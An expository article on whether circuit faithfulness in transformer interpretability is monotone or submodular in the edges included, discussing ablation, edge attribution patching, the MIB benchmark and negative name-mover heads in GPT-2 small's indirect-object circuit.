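# Whether circuit faithfulness is monotone or submodular in the edges included

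## Circuits, faithfulness and what monotone and submodular mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. One of its main tools is the circuit, a subset of a network's internal connections that researchers expect to reproduce the whole network's behavior on some task. They test a circuit by disabling every connection outside it and measuring its faithfulness, the share of the network's performance that remains.

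Faithfulness is monotone if adding edges to a circuit never lowers it, and submodular if a new edge never raises it more in a large circuit than in a smaller circuit inside that one. One might expect both properties, since adding edges brings a circuit closer to the full network. They matter because nobody can check every circuit. GPT-2 small, the language model that circuit researchers study most, has 32,491 edges and therefore 2^32,491 possible circuits. Search procedures check a tiny fraction of them, and arguments for trusting their results often assume that faithfulness is monotone, submodular or both.

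### The computation graph and the indirect object task

A transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between word positions, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats the heads and MLPs as nodes of a computation graph. An edge carries one node's output into the input of a later node. Each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so every node has an edge to every later node. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges because each edge into a head is counted separately for the head's query, key and value inputs.

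E is the set of all edges, and a circuit C is any subset of E. The empty circuit ∅ contains no edges, and the full model N contains all of them.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task that much of the later work uses as its test case. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" as the next word minus its raw score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

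The team traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output, and they depend on four earlier heads that turn their attention away from the repeated name. Two negative name movers make the correct answer less likely. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. So even on a simple task in a small model, some heads are useless without others, some duplicate others, and two counteract the rest.

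### Ablation

A circuit cannot run with the excluded edges missing, because every node needs the full sum over its incoming edges as input. Ablation replaces the value each excluded edge carries with a substitute.

The crudest substitute is zero. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results and pointed out that zero is arbitrary if later nodes rely on the average value as a constant offset. They instead used a head's average output over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This average preserves information about the grammar but not about which name appeared twice. Hanna and colleagues use the edge's value when the model runs on a corrupted input. For the IOI sentence, they change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", after which the model assigns "Mary" and "John" about equal probability.

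In their version, the input to a node v is

Σ over all edges e = (u, v) of [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ]

where i_e is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, z_u is the output of node u in the present run, and z′_u is the output of u on the corrupted input. With every i_e at 1 this is the ordinary model. With every i_e at 0 the model behaves as if it had read the corrupted sentence.

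How much an edge contributes to faithfulness depends on which other edges the circuit includes. If a circuit contains none of the edges into u, then u computes its corrupted output. Its output in the present run, z_u, therefore equals z′_u, and adding the edge from u to v changes nothing. If the circuit does include the edges into u, adding that same edge may improve faithfulness a great deal.

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the IOI circuit's score changes with the type of ablation and with whether one ablates edges or whole nodes. Some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Monotonicity is thus a property of a model, task, metric and ablation together, so the same network's faithfulness could be monotone under one ablation but not another.

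### The faithfulness score

The score in common use comes in this form from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the logit difference with circuit C running, m(∅) the logit difference with everything ablated, and m(N) the logit difference with the model intact. Substituting ∅ and N for C gives f(∅) = 0 and f(N) = 1 for any network where m(N) and m(∅) differ.

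Subtracting the baseline makes a small difference in practice. Without subtracting one, Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reached a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. If the fully ablated model still had a logit difference of 0.50, f would be 2.60 / 3.06, or 85%.

The formula fixes only the two end scores, 0 and 1. Other circuits can score outside that range, and far outside it when the denominator is small. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answers a multiple-choice marketing question. The intact model had a probability margin of −0.04 for the correct option, against −0.16 on the corrupted question. A circuit with a margin of 0.10 scored 2.15.

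Discovery methods usually return a family of circuits of different sizes. Let C_k be the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share k of the edges. Plotting f(C_k) against k gives the method's faithfulness curve, and Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve by two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark has both because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims. One is to find the components that help a model perform a task, and the other is to find every component that affects the task, including harmful ones.

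For a given family of circuits, CPR and CMD carry different information only if the faithfulness curve rises above 1. If f never exceeds 1, |1 − f| is just 1 − f, and CMD equals 1 − CPR. A monotone f can never exceed f(N) = 1, so if faithfulness were monotone, one metric would be enough. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD on the grounds that a method that correctly identifies strong negative edges will include them in its circuits, which lowers f and worsens the method's CMD.

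Some work replaces the score with a yes/no test. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the test as a predicate Φ(C, G), which is true when circuit C is faithful to the computation graph G by a chosen criterion. The criterion may be loose, such as an average error below some threshold on sample inputs, or very strict, such as provable agreement with the model across a continuous region of inputs. Any score can be turned into such a predicate, for example by accepting circuits with f(C) ≥ 0.85 or those with |1 − f(C)| ≤ 0.15. These two rules agree on every circuit that scores 1 or less, but only the first accepts a circuit that scores 1.3.

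### Monotone, submodular and their relatives

The remaining vocabulary belongs to the mathematics of set functions, which assign a number to every subset of some collection. Its basic quantity is the marginal gain, the change in f when an edge e joins a circuit S that lacks it:

gain of e at S = f(S + e) − f(S)

*Submodularity in Action* (2020) also calls this the discrete derivative, and it is like the slope of an ordinary function. The definitions of monotone and submodular follow from it.

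- f is monotone if no marginal gain is ever negative.
- f is submodular if an edge's gain never grows as the circuit grows. For any S inside a larger T, and any e outside T, f(S + e) − f(S) ≥ f(T + e) − f(T).
- f is supermodular if the inequality runs the other way, so that an edge's gain never shrinks.
- f is modular if it is both at once. Bach (2011), in *Learning with Submodular Functions*, proves that when f(∅) = 0 the modular functions are exactly the sums: each edge has a fixed weight, and f(C) adds up the weights of the edges in C.

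The table below gives four invented score functions for a network with three edges, a, b and c. Each column lists f for all eight circuits.

| Circuit | Additive | Diminishing | Increasing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| c | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| a, b | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| a, c | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b, c | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
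| a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edge c can be added to the empty circuit, to {a} or to {a, b}. In the additive column, its gain is −0.2 in all three cases. That function is modular, and therefore submodular, but it is not monotone because adding c always lowers the score. In the diminishing column, the gains are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the function is monotone and submodular. In the increasing column, the gains are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the function is monotone and supermodular. Here c adds nothing on its own but adds a fifth of the full score once a and b are included.

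The mixed column has no such pattern. Edge c has a gain of −0.1 at ∅, −0.1 at {a}, +0.1 at {b} and −0.2 at {a, b}, so whether it counts as a negative edge depends on the circuit it joins. Of the twelve marginal gains that three edges allow, only c's three negative gains are below zero, but they are enough to make the function not monotone.

A more direct test of submodularity looks at edges in pairs. The pairwise interaction of edges i and j, given a circuit S that contains neither, is

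f(S + i + j) − f(S + i) − f(S + j) + f(S)

which is the gain of i with j present minus the gain of i with j absent. Bach shows that f is submodular if and only if no interaction is positive, for any pair and any S. By the same argument it is supermodular if and only if none is negative, and modular if and only if all are zero. Three edges allow six interactions, since there are three pairs and the third edge can be in or out. All six are zero in the additive column, −0.1 in the diminishing column and +0.1 in the increasing one. In the mixed column they are:

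| Pair | Third edge absent | Third edge present |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| a and c | 0 | −0.3 |
| b and c | +0.2 | −0.1 |

One positive entry is enough to stop the function from being submodular, and the four negative entries stop it from being supermodular. The sign for a given pair can also change depending on what else is in the set. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives the example of milk and lemon, whose values are independent when only those two are bought. Adding tea makes them substitutes, because people don't usually want both in the same cup.

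Redundancy and dependence are the two extreme cases. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task alone. With each sub-circuit as a single unit, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For two edges in series, where neither does anything without the other, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

A yes/no predicate is monotone if adding edges never turns a yes into a no. It can be monotone even when the underlying score is not. In the mixed column, the rule f ≥ 0.65 is not monotone, because it accepts {a} but rejects {a, c}. The rule f ≥ 0.55 is monotone, because it accepts every circuit that contains a or b and rejects only the other two.

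### What a faithfulness curve can establish

Most published evidence about how faithfulness changes with circuit size comes as curves. A curve contains much less information than the function f because it covers only one chain of circuits from ∅ to N. With three edges, there are six such chains, one for each order of adding the edges, and each chain shows only three of the twelve marginal gains.

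A drop in faithfulness from a smaller circuit to a larger one refutes monotonicity if the drop exceeds the sampling error and the larger circuit contains the smaller one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the MIB benchmark. Some entrants uploaded an importance score for every edge, and the organisers took the top-scoring edges at nine sizes, which yields nested circuits. Entrants could instead upload nine separate circuits, which did not have to be nested. If a larger circuit lacks some edges that a smaller one has, a lower score for the larger circuit may come from the missing edges.

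Sometimes a single circuit is enough to show that f is not monotone, without a curve. Every circuit contains ∅ and lies inside N, so a monotone f must stay between 0 and 1, and any circuit that reliably scores above 1 or below 0 is a counterexample. Several methods on the MIB benchmark reach a CPR above 1, which requires at least one such circuit.

A rising curve does not prove that f is monotone. In the mixed column, adding the edges in the order b, c, a gives 0.7, 0.8 and 1, even though the function has three negative gains. The other five orders all show a dip, but a researcher who plotted only this one would miss it. Real curves can also miss dips because they have few points. Mueller and colleagues measure f at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the network's edges. On GPT-2 small, the smallest of these circuits has about 32 edges, and the last two differ by more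 than 16,000.

A curve that climbs steeply and then levels off is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because methods add the edges they rank highest first, and putting the big gains first makes almost any curve level off. In the increasing column, adding the edges in the order a, b, c gives gains of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which look like diminishing returns even though every edge in this function makes every other edge more valuable. Adding them in the order c, b, a gives gains of 0, 0.3 and 0.7.

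A faithfulness curve that steepens as edges are added can be evidence against submodularity, but only if the method measures the gain from every remaining edge at each step and adds the edge with the largest. Under submodularity, the edge added at each step would have had at least as large a gain one step earlier, when the method chose another edge whose gain was equal or larger, so the gains could never increase. Most curves instead come from ranking edges by attribution scores, which estimate each edge's effect separately and in advance. If such a curve steepens late, the cause may only be a poor ranking.

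A more basic obstacle is that a single curve, however finely sampled, never includes all the values needed for even one test of submodularity. Computing one interaction requires f at S, S + i, S + j and S + i + j. No chain passes through both S + i and S + j, because neither contains the other, so the test needs measurements off the chain.

### Three kinds of search that depend on the answer

Greedy selection builds a circuit by repeatedly adding the edge with the largest marginal gain. Its classical guarantee of reaching a fixed fraction of the best possible score at that size assumes that f is monotone and submodular. Threshold pruning deletes edges whose removal lowers f by less than a threshold, or whose attribution score falls below one. It can go wrong when edges interact, because either of two redundant edges seems unnecessary while the other is present. Binary search over size takes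 a ranked list of edges and repeatedly halves the range between a size that fails the faithfulness test and one that passes. It is guaranteed to find the smallest passing size only if every larger circuit built from the list also passes.

Binary search is appealing because it needs few tests. Hadad and colleagues compare it with trying to delete components one at a time. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the network's size for binary search, and in proportion to the size for one-at-a-time deletion. For the edges of GPT-2 small, that is roughly 15 tests against 32,491.

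## The view that edge contributions add up

Most circuit discovery methods give every edge an attribution score and then keep the edges with the best scores. They do not revise the scores as they select edges. This would be exactly right if faithfulness were modular, meaning that each edge made a fixed contribution.

### Scoring every edge at once

Activation patching measures the effect of a single edge exactly, by ablating only that edge and recording the drop in performance. This drop is f(N) − f(N − e), the marginal gain from adding e last. Measuring every edge this way takes one run of the model per edge. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes this as feasible for GPT-2 small but not for larger models, which have roughly a million edges.

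Edge attribution patching (EAP), which the researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all these effects together. Let L be a loss, here the logit difference with its sign reversed, so that a higher loss means worse performance. Ablating the edge from u to v changes v's input by z′_u − z_u. If the loss were a straight-line function of that input, it would change by this amount times the slope:

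a(e) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L(s)

Here ∇_v L(s) is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input when the model runs on the clean sentence s. An edge with a positive score helps, because ablating it raises the loss. Scoring every edge in the network takes three passes: a forward pass on the corrupted sentence for every z′_u, a forward pass on the clean sentence for every z_u, and a backward pass for every gradient.

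The slope at the clean input can misrepresent an edge's effect. Suppose performance depends on a single edge whose value t rises from 0 on the corrupted input to 1 on the clean one, and performance equals 2t until it levels off at 1. Ablating the edge reduces performance from 1 to 0, but the curve is flat at t = 1, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, uses the score

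a(e) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/K) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)), summing over k = 1, …, K

where x and x′ are the clean and corrupted sentences as the vectors that enter the model, and K is the number of steps. With K = 1 this is ordinary EAP. With K = 5, the value they chose, the slopes in the example are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the edge scores 0.8. EAP-IG also works with a different loss, the KL divergence between the patched and the intact model's output probabilities. EAP cannot use that loss, because its gradient at the clean input is always zero.

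### The sum that replaces faithfulness

Each score estimates the effect of ablating one edge, but testing a circuit means ablating thousands of edges together. To get from one to the other, let each edge's switch i_e take any value between 0 (ablated) and 1 (included). At the full model, where every switch is at 1, the slope of performance along i_e is exactly the EAP score a(e). The first-order estimate for a circuit C is therefore

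m(C) ≈ m(N) − Σ a(e), summing over the edges outside C

The scores of all edges add up to a fixed number, so subtracting the scores outside C ranks circuits in the same order as adding up the scores inside C. Selecting by score thus replaces f with

A(C) = Σ a(e), summing over the edges in C

which is modular. The additivity comes from the linear approximation and not from anything known about the network, since a linear approximation to any smooth function is a sum of separate terms. EAP-IG averages several slopes, but the methods that use it add up its scores in the same way.

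The circuit of n edges with the highest A is easy to find because it consists of the n highest-scoring edges. If a circuit contains edge j but leaves out a higher-scoring edge i, replacing j with i raises the total, so no other circuit of n edges can have a higher total.

The approximation leaves out interactions between edges. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) derives the leading interaction term for two edges that feed the same component. If the two ablations change the component's input by small amounts d₁ and d₂, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by about d₁ᵀ Q d₂, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of performance with respect to that input. The term is zero if everything downstream is linear, and it shrinks as the clean and corrupted inputs become more alike.

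Additivity can be nearly true for one task and badly wrong for another. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each attention head in two ways, by corrupting it in an otherwise clean run and by restoring it in an otherwise corrupted run. If effects added up, the two measurements would agree. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted sentence differs in one word. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corruption only swapped names and 0.509 when it introduced unrelated ones. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

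### From scores to a connected circuit

The n highest-scoring edges may not form a path from input to output. For example, a network might have an input, two middle nodes A and B, and an output. The edges from the input to A and B score 1 and 10, and the edges from A and B to the output score 3 and 2. With a budget of two edges, top-n selection picks the edge from the input to B and the edge from A to the output, which lie on different paths. A standard clean-up step then deletes every node that has no incoming or no outgoing edge, which leaves an empty circuit.

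Hanna and colleagues instead grow the circuit backwards, starting with only the output node. At each of n steps, their search considers only edges that lead into a node already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score, along with the node it comes from. Using absolute scores keeps edges that harm performance as well as those that help. Every node in the resulting circuit has a path to the output but may lack one from the input. In the example, the search adds the edge scoring 3 and then the edge scoring 2, and the clean-up step again deletes everything. The highest-scoring connected circuit runs through B, with a score of 12.

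Hanna and colleagues call this search greedy, but it builds the circuit without ever measuring f, so the classical guarantee for greedy selection does not cover it. They found that it gave more faithful circuits than top-n selection. They suspect that finding the best connected circuit exactly is NP-hard, in which case no known algorithm would do it quickly. Mueller and colleagues used top-n selection in the MIB benchmark and needed the backward search for only one of their methods.

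### How well separate scores work

Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. On some tasks, EAP-IG with the KL loss found circuits that met the performance target with under 1% of the edges. The circuit for naming a country's capital needed 300 edges, and the one for continuing a rising sequence of years needed 200.

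On the six main tasks, EAP-IG with the task's own metric always matched or beat EAP. When the model had to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with a country, EAP-IG's circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful at every size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the crucial edge from the input to the first MLP, and its circuits stayed completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. IOI was harder for both methods, and their circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the logit difference as the metric.

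In the MIB benchmark, EAP-IG had the best average on both CPR and CMD. On IOI, its CMD was between 0.00 and 0.04 across four models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random circuits. It did worse on harder tasks. For example, its CMD for Llama-3.1 was 0.22 on the Challenge half of a set of school science questions. Uniform gradient sampling, which jointly learns which edges to keep, did not beat EAP-IG overall.

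The approach is still standard in 2026. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends EAP-IG as its default. Much of the newer work computes the scores differently but still gives each edge its own score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists one successor that improves the gradient estimates and another that scores edges separately at each word position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with a different attribution rule. The top-ranked edges also seem to matter. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating only the 20 highest-ranked EAP-IG edges cut faithfulness below 0.1 in every model tested, while ablating other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage.

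These results show that the scores pick out good edges, which is a weaker claim than additivity because it requires only that the scores rank the edges correctly. For each of the four invented score functions in the previous section, taking the one or two edges with the highest exact patching scores gives a best circuit of that size, although only one of the functions is additive. The method fails on the earlier example of two identical sub-circuits, where both score zero because either can replace the other.

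The random circuits in MIB can be used to test additivity. If f were modular, a random share k of the edges would on average recover a share k of the performance, which gives a CPR of 0.5. Mueller and colleagues report values between 0.25 and 0.32. Their approximation of the area gives 0.25 for a curve that stays at 0 up to half the edges and reaches 1 only at the full model. In GPT-2 small, where the CPR is 0.25, a random half of the edges therefore seems to recover almost nothing. Diminishing returns cannot explain this, because under submodularity the scores of any set of edges and its complement must sum to at least 1, so random halves would average at least 0.5.

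### Maximising the total score exactly

If faithfulness were the sum of the scores, a circuit with a higher total would be more faithful. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They kept the EAP-IG scores but replaced the backward search with an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables and a linear objective and constraints. A solver can find the exact optimum, though the solving time grows quickly with the number of edges.

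The program has a variable x_e for each edge, equal to 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if not, and it maximises Σ a(e)·x_e under these constraints:

- The circuit has at most k edges.
- It includes the input node and the output node.
- It includes an edge only if it includes the nodes at both ends.
- Every node in it except the output has an outgoing edge in the circuit, and every node except the input has an incoming one.

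In the small example above, the program would find the circuit through B that both other methods miss.

Nikankin and colleagues ran the program on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B. The tasks were IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and the easier set of school science questions (ARC-Easy). In early experiments, the program reached much higher total scores than the greedy search, though they give no figures. The table shows faithfulness on the test sets, where lower CMD and higher CPR are better.

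| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, program | CPR, greedy | CPR, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.4901 | 2.5061 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.2658 | 2.5092 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.6155 | 5.4516 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.0612 | 1.0926 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.8769 | 1.9145 |
| Gemma-2, ARC-Easy | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.9104 | 1.8918 |

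The program's circuits did better in four of six cases on each metric, mostly by a few percent or less. These figures overstate the program's contribution because each program column includes a second change. For CMD, the team also required a minimum share of positive-scoring edges. For CPR, they dropped edges whose scores were unstable across resamples of the data.

On the validation sets, the program alone beat the greedy search in three of six cases on CMD and two of six on CPR. The largest gain in the table, for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, appears to come from the filtering. On the validation set for that case, filtering alone raised CPR from 2.26 to 2.62, while the program alone lowered it to 2.19.

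CPR is the fairer test of additivity, because a higher total could push a circuit's score above 1 and worsen CMD even if effects added up perfectly. However, circuits with less than a tenth of the edges make up only a tenth of CPR's area, and connectivity limits the choice of edges most in those circuits. This weighting could hide an improvement in small circuits, but it could not produce a loss. If the scores were exact and effects were additive, the program could not do worse than the greedy search at any size, apart from sampling error. It did worse on CPR in four of six validation cases, though the losses were under 3% and Nikankin and colleagues give no error bars.

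### Noisy scores or interacting edges

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the problem is a gap between EAP-IG's estimates and the "ground truth" importance of each edge, and they expect better estimates to reveal the benefits of exact optimisation. An optimiser is especially vulnerable to errors in the estimates because it tends to favour edges with overestimated scores.

The other explanation is that no set of fixed scores could track faithfulness, because an edge's contribution depends on the rest of the circuit. The idea of a ground-truth importance for each edge assumes additivity. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, since under either one the total score could rise without faithfulness rising.

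*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how the two faults differ mathematically. It studies attribution patching on components such as heads and neurons, where a second-order expansion contains two kinds of term. The first kind involves a single component and makes that component's score wrong. The second involves a pair of components and appears only when both change together. Correcting every individual score removes the single-component terms but leaves the pairwise ones.

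Attribution patching can make large errors in individual scores. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang found that its average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a few components account for most of the error. They also found that each component's error is consistent across prompts for the same task, so more data would not remove all of it.

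A cleaner test would run the integer program on GPT-2 small with exact patching scores. If circuits with higher total scores were still no more faithful, inaccurate scores could not be the reason. The closest existing evidence comes from Hanna and colleagues, who used their backward search to build circuits from exact scores. On IOI, these circuits quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG had levelled off at 0.6, so inaccurate scores matter there. On naming a word's category, however, circuits from exact scores did worse than those from EAP-IG with the KL loss. The EAP-IG circuits may have done better because they left out heads that hurt performance.

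MIB's results are similarly mixed. Exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small on IOI but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG had 0.03. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran exact patching on fewer examples and that it still measures each edge independently.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) avoids estimation error by ablating heads directly. In GPT-2 small on IOI, ablating the eleven name movers and backup name movers one at a time lowers the model's margin for the right name by a total of 0.67, while ablating them all together lowers it by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the sum of the separate effects roughly matched the joint effect. Additivity therefore fails for the heads that produce the answer, and more accurate scores for individual heads would not fix this.

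## The view that more edges can hurt

Even if every edge contributed a fixed amount to faithfulness, a single negative contribution would make faithfulness non-monotone. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads lower the model's score on the IOI task, and circuits that leave out such components can outperform the full model.

### Heads that work against the right answer

Wang and colleagues found the two negative name movers with path patching, which measures a head's direct effect on the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Patching the name movers this way sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching head 7 in layer 10 or head 10 in layer 11 raised it. In the intact model, these two heads therefore weaken the preference for the right name.

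The two heads resemble name movers with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended to a single name, then checked whether that name was among the five words the head promoted most. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for the name movers. For the negative name movers, they flipped the sign of the output and the figure was 98%, against 12% for an average head. They speculated that these heads help the model hedge, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

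*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the layer 10 head does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". A version of the head limited to this mechanism kept 76.9% of its effect. On web text, the head lowers the model's average loss and brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. In an IOI sentence, however, the right answer is a word that has already appeared, so the same mechanism lowers the right answer's logit.

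An edge is therefore negative only relative to a task and a metric. The logit difference rises with any extra confidence in "Mary", while the training loss also reflects the sentences where copying an earlier word is a mistake. An edge's effect also depends on the rest of the circuit. McDougall and colleagues found that the negative heads respond to the name movers' prediction, so these heads have little to suppress without the name movers.

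Wang and colleagues also report a case in which a larger circuit performs worse than a smaller one inside it. Their 26-head circuit had a logit difference of 3.10. The smaller circuit, which has no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, so it scored at least about 3.46. The extra heads therefore lower the logit difference by at least 0.36, about a tenth of the full model's value. The comparison does not identify the heads responsible, but at least one must have a negative marginal gain, whatever order one adds them in. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger circuit because it behaved more like the model in most of their tests that disabled further heads in both the circuit and the model.

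### Circuits that outperform the full model

Any circuit with f(C) > 1 shows that faithfulness is not monotone. If the missing edges are added back in any order, their marginal gains sum to f(N) − f(C) = 1 − f(C), so the negative gains must total 1 − f(C) or lower. If f(C) = 3, they total −2 or lower, which is at least twice the difference in score between the fully ablated model and the intact one.

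As long as the intact model has a larger logit difference than the ablated one, f(C) exceeds 1 exactly when the circuit's logit difference exceeds the intact model's. A small gap between the ablated and intact models can therefore inflate f, but it cannot move f across 1.

CPR is the average height of the faithfulness curve, so it also gives a minimum for the best circuit's score. The benchmark measures ten sizes, the last of which is the full model, which always scores 1 and carries a quarter of the weight. The nine smaller circuits must then average about (CPR − 0.25) / 0.75, and at least one of them must score at least that. The table applies this to the greedy baselines that Nikankin and colleagues report. Their integer program changed the scores only slightly.

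| Model and task | CPR | Average f of the nine smaller circuits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.49 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.27 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.62 | 7.2 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.88 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2, ARC-Easy | 1.91 | 2.2 |

All six CPR values are above 1. The weakest case is Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, where CPR is only slightly above 1 and the public test set has only 50 questions. The IOI results come from 10,000 sentences, and sampling error could not plausibly explain an average of 3.

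Mueller and colleagues found the same pattern with their own EAP-IG circuits, whose CPR was above 1 in ten of eleven combinations of model and task. The exception was Llama-3.1 on the harder science questions, at 0.98. Circuits built from exact patching scores also exceeded 1 on IOI, reaching 2.28 for GPT-2 and 1.19 for Qwen-2.5, so gradient estimates are not the cause. The proof makes no assumption about how researchers found the circuit, so a poor method can miss circuits that score above 1 but cannot produce one if f is monotone.

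### Signed and absolute rankings

Of the MIB benchmark's two metrics, CPR rewards leaving out negative edges, while CMD is meant to reward including them. Arad and colleagues consider the latter useful even when the behaviour under study is undesirable.

The two metrics therefore require different edge rankings. Mueller and colleagues rank by signed score when they compute CPR, which puts negative edges last. For CMD they rank by absolute score, which puts a strongly negative edge ahead of a weakly positive one. Suppose a network has four edges with additive effects and scores of 5, 3, 1 and −4. The full model's total is 5, so f is a circuit's total divided by 5.

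| Edges kept | Signed ranking | f | Absolute ranking | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5, 3 | 1.6 | 5, −4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5, 3, 1 | 1.8 | 5, −4, 3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5, 3, 1, −4 | 1.0 | 5, −4, 3, 1 | 1.0 |

The signed ranking has the higher average f, 1.35 against 0.75. The absolute ranking stays closer to 1, with an average distance of 0.25 against 0.35. Neither curve is monotone, even though this network has no interactions. The absolute curve meets the threshold f ≥ 0.85 with one edge, falls below it with two and three, and meets it again with four, so a binary search can give the wrong answer.

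A ranking method can do well on CPR and very badly on CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method, which learns a ranking by patching whole sets of components together, with MAttr, the method from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). Across twelve combinations of model and task in MIB, MAttr had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from circuits that scored above 1. Its values of 1 − CMD added up to only 1.0, against 9.1 for the new method, so its average CMD was about 0.92, against 0.24. By this measure, MAttr's circuits were further from the model than circuits that recovered nothing until the full model was included, which would have a CMD of about 0.75.

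Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked attention heads by signed and by absolute score on fifteen combinations of model and task. Their summary metric caps faithfulness at 1 and gives small circuits more weight. Signed rankings did better with all three scoring methods: 0.59 against 0.50 for exact patching, 0.53 against 0.43 for EAP, and 0.48 against 0.44 for EAP-IG. One likely reason is that absolute rankings add harmful heads before the circuit has enough helpful ones to offset them. The cap favours signed rankings, though, because it removes the penalty for faithfulness above 1.

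### Edges whose sign is uncertain

Signed rankings work only if the signs are right. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten resamples of the training data and found that 9.1% of edges changed sign across resamples for GPT-2 on IOI, and 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. A list of negative edges from a single run will therefore contain some errors. These figures do not show that important edges change sign, because sampling noise alone would flip edges whose true average effect is close to zero.

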